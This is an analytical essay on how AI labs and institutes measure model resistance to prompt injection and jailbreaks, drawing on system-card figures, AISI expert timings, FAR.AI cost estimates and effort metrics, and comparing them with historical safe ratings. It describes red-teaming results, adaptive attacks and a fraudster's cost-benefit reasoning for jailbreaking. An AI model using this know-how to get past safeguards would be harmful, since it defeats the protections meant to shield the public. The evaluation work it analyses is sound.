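Some of the tests that Anthropic calls adaptive were not adapted to the model being tested. The attacker in the coding tests learned on earlier models, and Anthropic then ran it on the new one. The professionals who wrote the browser attacks worked against Opus 4.7, which makes it hard to tell whether Opus 4.8 is any safer in the browser. Attacks succeeded in 78.3% of scenarios for Opus 4.7 and 62.8% for Opus 4.8, but a model would be expected to do worst against attacks designed for it. Opus 4.8 did worse on the graphical interface, where attacks succeeded in seven of 14 scenarios, compared with one for Opus 4.7. Anthropic concedes that the browser attacks may miss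 weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8.

In May, Gray Swan ran a one-week competition that came closest to testing the new model against people adapting their attacks to that model itself. Experts competed for prizes by attacking Opus 4.8 and other models in 12 scenarios, without knowing which model was which. Opus 4.8 ranked between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and ahead of comparable models from other companies. Anthropic was still setting up the equivalent competition for Opus 5 when it released that model in July.

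The adaptive tests are arguably too harsh. Anthropic points out that its attackers practise on the test scenarios and get many attempts at each, whereas a real attacker usually does not know how the target is set up and risks detection with each attempt. This argument seems right for an attack on one well-guarded company, but weaker for malicious instructions on public web pages, where the attacker can rent or download an agent, practise on it in private, and publish only what works. A real attacker may also be willing to spend much longer than the testers did.

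### Opus 5 and its rivals on a fixed set

By July 2026, ART was no longer useful for comparing Claude models because most of them did about equally well on it. Anthropic replaced it with the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which Gray Swan built with Anthropic, other developers, and the British and American government institutes that test AI. It has 28 scenarios in coding, computer use and tool use, and 1,130 attacks that competitors wrote and that worked on several models. In each scenario, the attacker's goal is an irreversible action, such as deleting data or moving money.

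Opus 5 failed 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15, the lowest rates of any model tested.

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
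| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its rivals' models through their public services, which may include safeguards. If they do, the rivals' models alone are weaker than the table suggests, and the gap between the models is wider. But customers use complete products, and Anthropic's products add safeguards that the table leaves out, so the table is not a clean comparison of either models or products. Anthropic also set aside its figure for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro because the competitors who wrote the attacks had tried them on that model while writing them.

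The size of Anthropic's lead depends on the attempt limit. On a single attempt, attackers succeeded 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, roughly 15 times the 0.2% rate against Opus 5. Within 15 attempts, they were 10 times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5. The ratio would presumably shrink further with many more attempts, since no rate can exceed 100%.

The limit on attempts has an even larger effect on Opus 5's headline figure of 2.0%. Anthropic chose the new benchmark partly because it separates models after only a few attempts, which makes it cheaper to run and easier to read. In the same card, the coding attacker with 200 attempts succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios, or 32.5%. The tests and attackers differ, so the limit alone does not explain the gap. Still, a reader who saw only the benchmark would have little idea that the higher figure was possible.

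A low score on a fixed set like this one shows that attacks which broke several other models mostly fail on the tested model, and that a careless attacker who copies known methods will usually fail too. Because every model faces the same attacks, the score is also a fairly good way to rank models, provided nobody wrote the attacks against one of them in particular. But the score doesn't show how long a capable person would need to find an attack that is not on the list.

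### No successes in 129 scenarios

Opus 5's browser result attracted the most attention. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of zero across 129 scenarios. That figure is correct for Opus 5 with Anthropic's strongest safeguards, which the company calls auto mode. In auto mode, detectors called probes check incoming material before the model acts on it, and a classifier blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both.

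| Browser scenarios with at least one success (of 129, with thinking) | No safeguards | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 71 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81 | 1 |

Most of the protection for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 comes from auto mode, since both models fail in more than half of the scenarios without it. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 depend on it much less. The kind of safeguard also matters, as the Opus 4.8 row shows. With the safeguards Anthropic used in May, that model failed in five scenarios.

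The tests ran in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, which always has the probes switched on, even when auto mode is off. The table has no column for Cowork with auto mode off, because Anthropic wanted to compare the bare model with the safest setup. Customers who use Cowork that way can only guess that the right number of scenarios for them is between 0 and 11.

Even if the scenarios were a random sample of what agents meet on the web, zero out of 129 would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with attacks succeeding in up to 2.3% of scenarios within ten attempts. They are not a random sample. The Opus 4.8 results without safeguards are identical in the May and July cards, so these appear to be the same attacks that the professionals wrote against Opus 4.7. For Opus 5 they are close to a fixed set, although a difficult one. The zero is good evidence that those attacks no longer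 work against auto mode. Finding out how auto mode holds up against people who study it and look for a way around it would require a test like the competition that Anthropic was preparing.

Since releasing the July figures, Anthropic has published a system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The tests of Opus 5 do not show how well these newer models resist prompt injection.

### What other developers publish

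OpenAI publishes less detail than Anthropic about prompt injection. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covers the subject in a single section. OpenAI tested known attacks on connectors, which link its models to outside services, and reported a robustness score, where higher is better. Readers cannot compare this score with Anthropic's rates for repeated attempts in a browser, because it covers a fixed set of attacks in one setting. In December 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

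When the Opus 4.6 card came out, VentureBeat noted that it broke attack success rates down by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. Publishing this breakdown puts Anthropic at a disadvantage, because a figure such as 78.6% is likely to be quoted on its own. A rival that publishes only a single score on known attacks has no such figure to be quoted, so its absence is weak evidence that the rival's model is safer. Buyers who want to compare the companies have to rely mainly on tests that Anthropic ran or helped to design.

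## Safeguards measured in hours of expert work

Anthropic's prompt-injection tests measure how often an attacker succeeds within a limited number of attempts. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, instead defines what counts as breaking a system and measures how long its staff, acting as attackers, take to do it.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on two years of testing. To test safeguards, the institute's experts look for universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests to the same system. Someone who wants help with a long and dangerous project needs one, because a single harmful answer isn't enough. The experts found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested, and the answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model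 with no safeguards.

The time experts need to break a system distinguishes systems that would all get the same mark on a pass-or-fail test. In tests using requests about biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public attack on one system. On another system, released six months later, experts spent over 7 hours and had to invent a new attack. The institute puts this at about 40 times as long.

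Xander Davies, who leads the institute's attack team, gave more timings in a talk and called hours "a pretty rough metric". The table combines the institute's headline comparison with the timings in Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*.

| What differs | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different companies | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |
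| Requests to one model: other harmful topics or biological misuse | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours |

The last row matters most to anyone who wants to certify a model as a whole. One model was about 30 times as hard to break on biology as on other topics, because its developer had built extra defences for biology. A certificate that listed only the 5-hour figure for biology would mislead a bank worried about fraud.

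The institute's experts broke open-weight models very quickly, in about the time they needed for the less well defended closed models. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can run a copy privately and remove its safety training, and the developers cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

The institute found only a weak link between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. Using data from a public competition in which people attacked AI agents, it compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The R² was 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for about 10% of the differences in robustness. Davies sees a slight upward trend, but says the large gains came from companies' investment in defences, such as separate classifiers that monitor the conversation.

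These timings support much weaker conclusions than the 40-fold figure suggests. That figure compares only two unnamed systems, and recent models from different companies can differ tenfold, so it is unclear how much of the gap reflects progress over six months. The testers were the institute's own specialists, and the institute expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack. Biological misuse is also one of the most heavily defended areas, so 7 hours was close to the best result the industry could show at the time. The timing stopped when the model complied, but the institute cautions that compliance may not indicate risk, because the answer could be wrong or a novice might be unable to use it.

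### Timings and prices from 2026

In his December 2025 talk, Davies said it took 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards on topics outside biology. His team has since tested newer models, and it needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then the newest ChatGPT, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a 2026 New York Times article in The Indian Express. Developers have probably extended their strongest defences to hacking, although the two figures come from different models and tests.

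OpenAI reports using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. According to the security vendor Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card, the institute still found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI says it blocked the specific attacks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

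FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures effort in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built a toolkit that combines publicly known jailbreak techniques at random, and ran 1,000 combinations against each of four models in July. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas covering weapons and hacking. They also tried 500 combinations that experts had put together.

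| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random combinations | Universal, of 500 expert combinations | Cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, and estimates that if one exists, an attacker who searched in the same way would probably have to spend at least that much to find it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary for general readers, adds that the dollar figures assume the use of FAR.AI's own tools and are not a market price.

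An attacker who adapts to the target's replies could pay far less. Timm and colleagues left out all methods that do this, though they describe them as powerful. The institute's experts, who broke versions of GPT-5.6 within hours, may use them. The two results don't contradict each other, because the experts broke pre-launch versions that OpenAI then repaired. But a price based only on non-adaptive attacks, like a score on a fixed attack set, may not hold for an attacker who adapts.

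### Effort in place of time

*Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) proposed measuring a system's security by the effort an attacker spends before the next breach. The idea came from reliability engineering, where engineers can state how long a machine will run, on average, before it fails. The official security ratings of the time described the protections built into a system, but nobody could work out from them how the system would fare under attack. The paper measured effort instead of calendar time because a system that nobody attacks can go for years without a breach and still be easy to break.

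They presented the idea as tentative and raised several difficulties. Effort includes time, money, skill and equipment, which may not add up to a single number. Attackers differ, and the reward for a breach affects how much effort they will put in. The system's owner may never learn about some breaches, let alone the hours that went into failed attempts.

Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A Quantitative Model of the Security Intrusion Process Based on Attacker Behavior*, collected the kind of data the proposal needed. They had students try to break into a university computer system and record their working time. Based on the results, they suggested that an attacker goes through three phases. He rarely succeeds while he is still learning. He then tries standard, known attacks, and breaches become much more frequent. Once those run out, he has to invent attacks, and breaches become rare again.

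In the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, which reliability engineers use to model random failures. Under this distribution, the chance of a breach in the next hour is the same however long the attacker has already worked, and the average time between breaches is enough to describe the whole process. This suggested that the mathematics of reliability might also apply to breaches.

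The institute's 10-minute test seems to fall in the standard phase because it used a public attack. The 7-hour test required a new attack, which seems to put it in the phase of invention, where Jonsson and Olovsson had the least reason to expect a regular pattern. The mathematics therefore works best for poorly defended systems.

Even if the exponential pattern held for new attacks, a single observation of 7 hours would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average of anywhere from about 2 to about 280 hours. To narrow the range, the institute would need many separate teams to work on the same system, each starting without knowing what the others had found.

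### Putting effort on a common scale

Hours depend on who is working. Researchers have recently proposed several measures of effort that depend less on the tester.

The simplest is an average cost per success. *TRACE* (2026) defines it as

cost per success = average effort per request / attack success rate

Suppose an attacker averages 20 queries per request against a defended model and succeeds on 40% of requests. He needs 50 queries per success. If he averages 4 queries per request against an undefended model and succeeds on 80% of them, he needs only 5 queries per success, so the defence has increased the queries needed tenfold. Figures from different tests are hard to compare because each test may measure effort in a different unit.

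In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measure effort in arithmetic operations, so that very different attacks share one unit. The idea comes from cryptography, where the work factor of a code is the amount of computing needed to break it. For each attack, they add up the operations used by the target model, by any model that writes the attacks and by the judge. They then plot the share of requests broken against the average computing used per request. The table gives the point on this curve where the attack has broken half of the requests, in trillions of operations, for some of the small open models they tested.

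| Model | Attack that uses the model's weights | Attack that another model rewrites | Ready-made templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

The weight-based attack takes 20 times as much effort on the largest Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest. But an attacker can choose the method, and the template attack, which requires the least effort, takes only 2.8 times as much on the largest model as on the smallest. The extra safety training on Qwen3 raised the effort needed for the easiest attack by about 16%, but made the model easier to break with the weight-based attack. A certifier using this measure would have to report the least effort required by any attack tried, and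 an untested attack might require even less.

Costs also varied by harm category, by up to about fivefold within a single model. This resembles the institute's finding that a model can be strong on one topic and weak on others.

These attacks need too little computing to deter anyone. The weight-based runs took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics chip for 200 requests, or about 1 to 3 minutes per request. The hard part was inventing the attack methods, and an operation count does not include that work. The trials also stopped after ten queries, so "not reached" means only that the attack had not succeeded on half of the requests by then.

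Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, count queries to the target model instead. Their argument is that each query gives the provider another chance to notice the attacker, whereas computing on the attacker's own machine is invisible to the provider. A failed attack scores 0. A successful one scores

1 − c · (K/N)²

where K is the number of extra queries after the first, N is the maximum allowed, and c sets the size of the penalty. They chose c = 0.2. An attack that succeeds at once scores 1, one that needs half the allowed queries scores 0.95, and one that needs all of them scores 0.8.

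With these settings, the measure can hide nearly as much as the plain success rate. An attack that takes hundreds of queries loses at most a fifth of its score, and no data supports that limit. For one of the three attacks Menon and Cheng tested, the discounted rates on the three target models were 13.6%, 24.8% and 48%, each exactly 0.8 times the plain rate. Every success had received the full penalty, so the discounted rates added no information. Menon and Cheng recommend reporting both rates. The size of the penalty should depend on whether real monitoring catches attackers who send more queries, which they have not yet tested.

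Effort also depends on how capable the attacker is compared with the target. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, had 22 language models attack 29 others, over 600 pairings, with up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. They measured the capability gap as the attacker's score minus the target's on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. For a given target, the success rate followed an S-shaped curve as the gap changed. It was high while the attacker was ahead and fell quickly once the target was ahead.

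Across the models that Panfilov and colleagues tested, the target's capability explained 83% of the variation in how easily the strongest attacks broke it, after they set aside four early Llama models that were unusually robust. This looks inconsistent with the institute's R² of 0.097, but the type of attacker may explain part of the difference. The institute's data came from human attackers, and Panfilov and colleagues assume that a human attacker would score about 90% on MMLU-Pro, against about 62% for their best attacking model. When the attacker is far ahead of every target, all the targets sit on the flat top of the curve, where an increase in the target's capability makes little difference.

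Panfilov and colleagues forecast from the same curve that human testers will become less effective as models improve. So far the institute's experts have kept bypassing safeguards, though it now takes them hours on the best-defended systems. Their ability can also change. New York Times reporters watched them use an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts. The capability gap also doesn't account for filters outside the model, and developers can spend very different amounts on defending two models with the same test score, as the early Llama models suggest.

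All of these measures treat each attacker as starting from nothing. In practice, once one person publishes a universal jailbreak, the next person needs only to look it up. The institute's 10-minute result was a case of this, and it reflects the time needed to find and use a known attack more than the difficulty of inventing it. Preparation can also carry over between models. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that attacks prepared on one model succeeded on 15% of requests to a different one.

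### Comparing the cost with the gain

The cost of an attack is useful when compared with what the attacker stands to gain. If a skilled attacker's time is worth $200 an hour, breaking the 7-hour system costs $1,400 and breaking the 10-minute system costs about $33. If the true average for the 7-hour system is between 2 and 280 hours, breaking it costs between about $400 and $56,000.

Now take a fraudster who wants a model's help and makes an extra $50 each time he gets it. His profit is

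gain per use × uses before the developer blocks the attack − cost of finding the attack

A fraudster who spends $1,400 on a jailbreak and earns $50 per use breaks even after 28 uses. If the developer notices and blocks the jailbreak after ten, he has lost $900, so a sensible fraudster who expected this would not start. Blocking it after five uses would halve the share of his costs he recovers, as would doubling the hours of work. An hours rating does not include how quickly the developer reacts, although that matters just as much to this fraudster. With an open-weight model, the developer can never block the attack, so he can eventually recover any finite cost.

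Sharing a jailbreak changes the result more than anything else. Ten fraudsters who split the $1,400 pay $140 each and break even after three uses. If someone posts the jailbreak for free, each newcomer's only cost is the time it takes to find and apply it, which is worth $33 and is covered by one use. Until the developer fixes the jailbreak, anyone can get past the safeguards in 10 minutes instead of 7 hours.

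The fraudster can also switch models. If a model that costs $58 to break would serve him equally well, he has no reason to spend $1,400, and the stronger safeguards just move the fraud to a competitor's model. They protect the public only to the extent that the well-defended model can do something the others can't. The institute similarly argues that other developers will eventually match any given capability more cheaply, but strong safeguards on the most capable systems delay criminals' use of it and give defenders time to prepare.

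The comparison fails for attackers who want to kill people rather than make money. A determined group could easily raise $1,400. For such attackers, the more useful part of the institute's finding is that an expert did the 7 hours of work. If only a few hundred people could do that work, a government can learn from the rating how many people it needs to worry about, and the dollar figure is almost irrelevant.

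The assumed rate of $200 an hour may not last, because AI models can now do some of this kind of work. In a test published in December 2026, the institute had OpenAI's models attack a simulated company network that it had designed without any deliberate weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 to gain control of the target machines, and the older GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The still older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. No security staff were watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended.

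That test measured how well a network resists an attacker, not how well a model's safeguards do, because the UK AI Security Institute had switched off the models' own safeguards (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). But it does give a price for skilled attacking work of about $11 an hour. If AI models could search for jailbreaks at that price and at an expert's speed, which nobody has shown, breaking the 7-hour system would cost about $76.

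## Burglary insurance and safes rated by time to open

People were timing expert attackers long before they tested AI. At the Great Exhibition in London in 1851, the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs set out to open two locks that the British public believed nobody could pick. *The spectacle of security* (Churchill, 2015) reconstructs the episode from the archive of Chubb, which had made one of them. Hobbs opened the Chubb lock within half an hour, though Chubb disputed that he had done so fairly. The other lock, made by Bramah, had stood for decades in the firm's shop window next to an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could pick it. An earlier challenger had failed after a week. Hobbs succeeded after 51 hours of work spread over 16 days.

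People at the time disagreed about what the 51 hours meant. Testing laboratories later found ways to measure opening times that insurers could use.

### Lock contests and real burglars

Lock-makers held contests because customers could not judge a lock before buying it and no longer trusted advertisements. A rival's locksmith made a convincing attacker because he badly wanted to win. But Bramah complained that Hobbs had sole access to the lock for 16 days and kept an instrument in the keyhole throughout, which no burglar could do. Several observers agreed that the lock was still secure for practical purposes.

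In another way the contests were too easy on the products, because most of them allowed only picking, while burglars could also use force or copy keys. In the mid-1860s the safe-maker George Price examined 36 recent safe-breakings and found only two in which the thieves had picked the lock. The gang that stole gold from a South-Eastern Railway train in 1855 used copied keys to open safes with Chubb locks. In the Cornhill burglary of 1865, thieves broke into a London jeweller's shop and forced the safe itself rather than its lock. Churchill argues that the contests had led manufacturers to focus on locks and neglect safes.

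The contests therefore assumed an attacker with far more time than a burglar and far fewer methods. Security depends on how long it takes to get in compared with how long the burglar has before somebody comes. A newspaper, the *Standard*, came close to this comparison in 1865, when it observed that picking the best locks took longer than a burglar would dare to spend.

Contestants also had no neutral judge. The lock-maker Michael Parnell won a libel case against the Chubb foreman who had picked his lock in public. The jury at an 1867 contest between two safe-makers in Paris broke up without a verdict amid allegations of corruption. No one settled how long a result stayed valid, either. Hobbs failed to pick a lock by Edwin Cotterill within a 24-hour limit in 1854, and eight years later Cotterill was still dismissing doubts about its security. Hobbs believed that locks needed regular public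 testing to show they could still stop the burglars of the day.

Some commentators feared that the contests would teach burglars to pick locks. Churchill finds no sign that criminals got much better at it as a result, perhaps because they had easier ways in.

### Insurers need a rating

Burglary insurance in Britain dates from around 1889, when the Burglary Insurance Corporation registered as a company. Moss (2011) argues in *Burglary Insurance and the Culture of Fear in Britain, c. 1889–1939* that insurers' advertising deliberately played on the fear of burglars, while the contracts protected insurers against careless householders and false claims. According to Churchill (2016) in *Security and visions of the criminal*, the market seems to have stayed fairly small until the 1920s.

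An insurer who covers the contents of a safe has to know roughly how hard it is to open, but cannot have someone try to break into every customer's safe. The cheapest solution is to look at how the manufacturer built it. *Safe Burglary Ratings Explained* describes American insurers' B and C classes as depending only on the thickness of the steel. A class C safe has a door at least one inch thick and a body at least half an inch thick, and a class B safe has thinner steel. Anyone with a ruler can check the class, but it doesn't show how long the safe would hold out against a person with tools.

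A rating can also cover the wrong danger. In *Safes That Are Unsafe*, a 1926 newspaper article about a series of London burglaries, the head of a safe company said the safes had been made to resist fire, not thieves. He rejected the theory that the thieves had used a mysterious new drill.

By then Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American organisation, was testing protection against both fire and burglary. It had started some thirty years earlier with one engineer and some simple electrical testing equipment. *A Symbol of Safety* (Brearley, 1923), UL's own history, has one chapter on fire tests for safes and another on burglary, which covers the grading of alarm systems and the mechanical resistance of the things they protect.

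### Net working time

UL's current burglary standard, UL 687, rates a safe by how many minutes it withstands attack with specified kinds of tool. UL reaffirmed the latest edition, *Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), in 2020. The letters in a class name show the kinds of attack, and the number gives the minutes. "X6" means testers may attack the body of the safe as well as the door and front face. The table follows the list of classes in UL (2009) but omits one class, for deposit safes.

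| Letters | Kinds of attack | Door and front face only | Door and body |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL | Tools | TL-15, TL-30 | TL-15X6, TL-30X6 |
| TRTL | Tools and torches | TRTL-30 | TRTL-15X6, TRTL-30X6, TRTL-60X6 |
| TXTL | Tools, torches and explosives | none | TXTL-60X6 |

According to the retailer Safe and Vault Store, the rated minutes count only the time a tool is touching the safe, so a real burglary takes much longer. If two burglars had their tools on a TL-15 safe for a third of the time and spent the rest changing equipment, resting and listening for footsteps, they would need 45 minutes to open it.

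According to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, two testers attack the safe, and the TL-30 test is nearly identical to the TL-15 test but lasts twice as long. In both tests, the testers succeed if they open the door or make a six-square-inch hole through the door or front face. Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification* describes TL-15 as a limited degree of protection against common mechanical and electrical hand tools.

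A buyer who compares only the minutes can miss which parts of a safe UL tested. TL-30 and TL-30X6 safes are both rated for 30 minutes, but UL has timed attacks on the sides of only the TL-30X6. A burglar who can reach the side of a TL-30 safe may need much less than 30 minutes.

Timed tests for buildings have the same limitation. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Timed Evaluation of Forced-Entry-Resistant Systems* (2021) defines the threat by the tools, the number of attackers and the sophistication of the attack. Together these factors form a threat model, and a resistance time in minutes means little without one.

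### Resistance units

The European standard for safes, EN 1143-1, also weights the minutes by the kind of tool. Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014) reprints the 2012 European text with some local additions. The result is a number of resistance units (RU). One unit is the resistance a safe shows to one minute's work with a tool whose coefficient is 1 and whose basic value is 0. For each attack, the laboratory calculates

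resistance value = (total minutes of tool use × highest coefficient among the tools used) + sum of the tools' basic values

The coefficient, in units per minute, accounts for noise, smoke, fumes and anything else that makes someone more likely to notice. The basic value is a fixed amount for each tool, based on how hard the tool is to obtain, bring to the site and use there, and on the knowledge needed to use it well. The formula therefore combines the burglar's time, risk of detection and preparation.

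To see how it works, take some invented numbers. A team gets into a safe by using a quiet tool for 6 minutes and a noisy one for 9. The quiet tool has a coefficient of 5 and a basic value of 2, and the noisy one has a coefficient of 10 and a basic value of 14. The noisy tool's coefficient applies to all 15 minutes, so the resistance value is

(6 + 9) × 10 + (2 + 14) = 166 RU

The team then tries again on an undamaged part of the safe with the quiet tool alone, and it takes 20 minutes:

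20 × 5 + 2 = 102 RU

The second attack took longer, but it counts as easier because a quieter burglar would be less likely to be caught. The purpose of the test is to find the lowest value, so the safe's grade is based on 102. Grade III requires 120 units for complete access and Grade II requires 80, so this is a Grade II safe, provided it also meets the other requirements for that grade.

Complete access means a hole about 35 centimetres across or a door that opens wide enough. For safes, the laboratory also measures partial access, which means a hole about 12 centimetres across. The thresholds for partial access are lower from Grade I upwards.

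The test conditions mostly favor the attackers. The testers receive the manufacturer's drawings, may run exploratory tests, and choose the tools and plan of attack they think will give the lowest score. The laboratory disables features such as time locks if they would raise the score. The clock stops while the testers clear debris or inspect their progress, but only two people may work on the safe at once.

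The test leaves out lock-picking, but the locks have to meet a separate European standard, with a stronger class of lock for the higher grades. There are separate optional tests for explosives, gas (for cash-machine safes) and core drilling, and a safe that passes one carries an extra mark. A grade without that mark doesn't show how well the safe resists that kind of attack.

A grade is based on very few attacks. The laboratory has to make only one for partial access and one for complete access, plus more if some part of the safe is built differently and looks weaker. According to the introduction to the standard, the results also depend on the testers' skill. The grades are far enough apart to limit the effect of some of this error. From Grade I to Grade VII, each threshold for complete access is about one and a half times the previous one, so a team that was 10% slower than another would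 usually reach the same grade.

### From a grade to a sum of money

An insurer can use a safe's grade to limit how much it will cover for the contents. According to American Security Safes, US insurers may require a safe with a TL class for certain levels of cover. Standards Malaysia's edition has an annex with suggested limits, which it describes as the British insurance ratings published by ECB-S, a European certification scheme for safes. The annex prints the limits without a unit (9.00, for example), but they are almost certainly in thousands of euros, since a limit of €9 would be too low to be useful. The last column divides the limit by the resistance value.

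| Grade | Resistance units for complete access | Suggested limit | Limit per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | €9,000 | €300 |
| I | 50 | €15,000 | €300 |
| II | 80 | €26,000 | €325 |
| III | 120 | €51,000 | €425 |
| IV | 180 | €88,000 | €489 |
| V | 270 | €146,000 | €541 |
| VI | 400 | €219,000 | €548 |

These limits are recommendations, and the owner has to agree the actual figure with an insurer. According to the annex, international banks and expensive jewellers generally need Grade V.

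The policy's limit caps the insurer's loss and gives the owner a reason not to keep more in the safe than the policy covers. Keeping less in the safe reduces what a burglar can gain, and the steel increases the time and effort he needs to open it. An insurer can therefore accept that somebody could open any safe, as long as the contents aren't worth the effort.

The burglar's labour is only a small part of what protects a safe. With tools rated at 10 units a minute, and ignoring the basic values, a Grade VI safe would take 40 minutes of tool contact. A pair of burglars would earn €219,000, or about €5,500 a minute. Even if the real job took all night, they would earn much more than any realistic wage. The insurance limits would be far too high if effort were the only protection. They make sense because every extra minute adds to the risk of arrest, and because few people have the tools and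 experience to open a Grade VI safe at all.

This may also explain why the limits rise faster than the resistance. A Grade VI safe has about 13 times the resistance of a Grade 0 safe but a limit 24 times as high, so a burglar who cared only about money per minute would prefer the Grade VI safe. An insurer who sets such limits must believe that the danger of burglary falls faster than the opening time rises, either because the risk of detection grows with time or because fewer burglars can open the stronger safes. The annex gives no reasons, so this explanation is a guess.

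### How alarms and guards change the value of a minute

A safe only has to hold out until somebody arrives. The owner is protected if

time to open the safe > time until someone detects the burglar + time for help to arrive

If an alarm goes off as soon as a burglar touches the safe and the guards need 20 minutes to get there, a TL-30 safe should be enough, since even UL's testers, working without a break, could not have opened it in that time. If there is no alarm and the shop is shut from Saturday evening until Monday morning, the burglar has more than 30 hours. The difference between a TL-15 and a TL-30 safe then hardly matters, and either gives almost no protection.

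How strong a safe needs to be also depends on the alarm. An alarm on the doors and windows goes off before the burglar reaches the safe, which leaves him less time to open it, so a weaker safe may be enough. An alarm that only rings a bell in an empty street may not bring anybody. Brearley's 1923 chapter on burglary already dealt separately with local alarms and with systems connected to a central station. The European standard requires safes of Grade III and above to have a hole for an alarm cable or some other provision for connecting an alarm.

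Occasional patrols can leave burglars enough time to open a safe. The Cornhill jeweller was scrupulous about security, and the police passed his shop regularly, but the thieves still had time to force his safe. The relevant figure is the longest gap between patrols, which a burglar can learn by watching the building.

### Whether rated safes stop burglars

The standards describe laboratory attacks and don't report how often burglars get into safes of each grade. There is better historical evidence that burglars change their methods than that they give up. Good locks do seem to have stopped thieves from picking them. In the 1850s, Price looked for a case in which a thief had picked a good modern lock and could not find one. Thieves instead used copied keys, attacked the body of the safe, or came through a wall or a trapdoor. Some then got better at forcing safes, and manufacturers started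 to advertise that their products could withstand drills.

Burglars could also choose other victims. Most private houses kept cheap, old-fashioned locks throughout the nineteenth century. Moss cites the historian V. A. C. Gatrell, who found that recorded burglary kept rising in the Victorian and Edwardian periods while other kinds of theft declined. People who bought good safes may still have been much safer than their neighbours, so the rise doesn't show that the safes failed. An insurer that covers only well-protected premises benefits if burglars target the neighbours instead, but the town as a whole may not.

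Several features of burglary still make a rating in minutes useful. The burglar has to be there in person with his tools, and each minute he stays carries the same risk of arrest. Hardly anyone can attack a thousand safes in one night or hire a thousand helpers to work on one door.

A burglar also has to spend the rated minutes again on every safe. The testers study the drawings and plan the attack before the clock starts, so the rating assumes a burglar who already knows the best way in. If someone published the plan the next day, the rating should still be roughly right. Most of the expert hours reported for AI systems, by contrast, go into finding an attack that other people can then copy. Part of Hobbs's 51 hours also went into finding a method, since someone who had learned it would presumably have needed less time to open a second lock of the same design.

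Burglars' tools also change slowly enough for a committee to keep up. The 2012 European standard replaced a 2005 edition that the committee had amended in 2009, and the British version, BSI's *Secure storage units* (2012), remained in force until May 2019. The main addition in 2012 was a gas test for cash-machine safes, presumably because thieves had started using gas. Owners who had already bought a high-grade safe had no rating for gas attacks, but those whose safes thieves had not yet attacked had time to replace or reinforce them.

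Finally, forcing a safe open leaves evidence. The insurer finds out about the loss within days, can usually tell how the thieves got in, and can lower its limits for a grade that is doing badly. The European standard helps by requiring that removing the plug from an unused cable hole from the outside leave visible traces.

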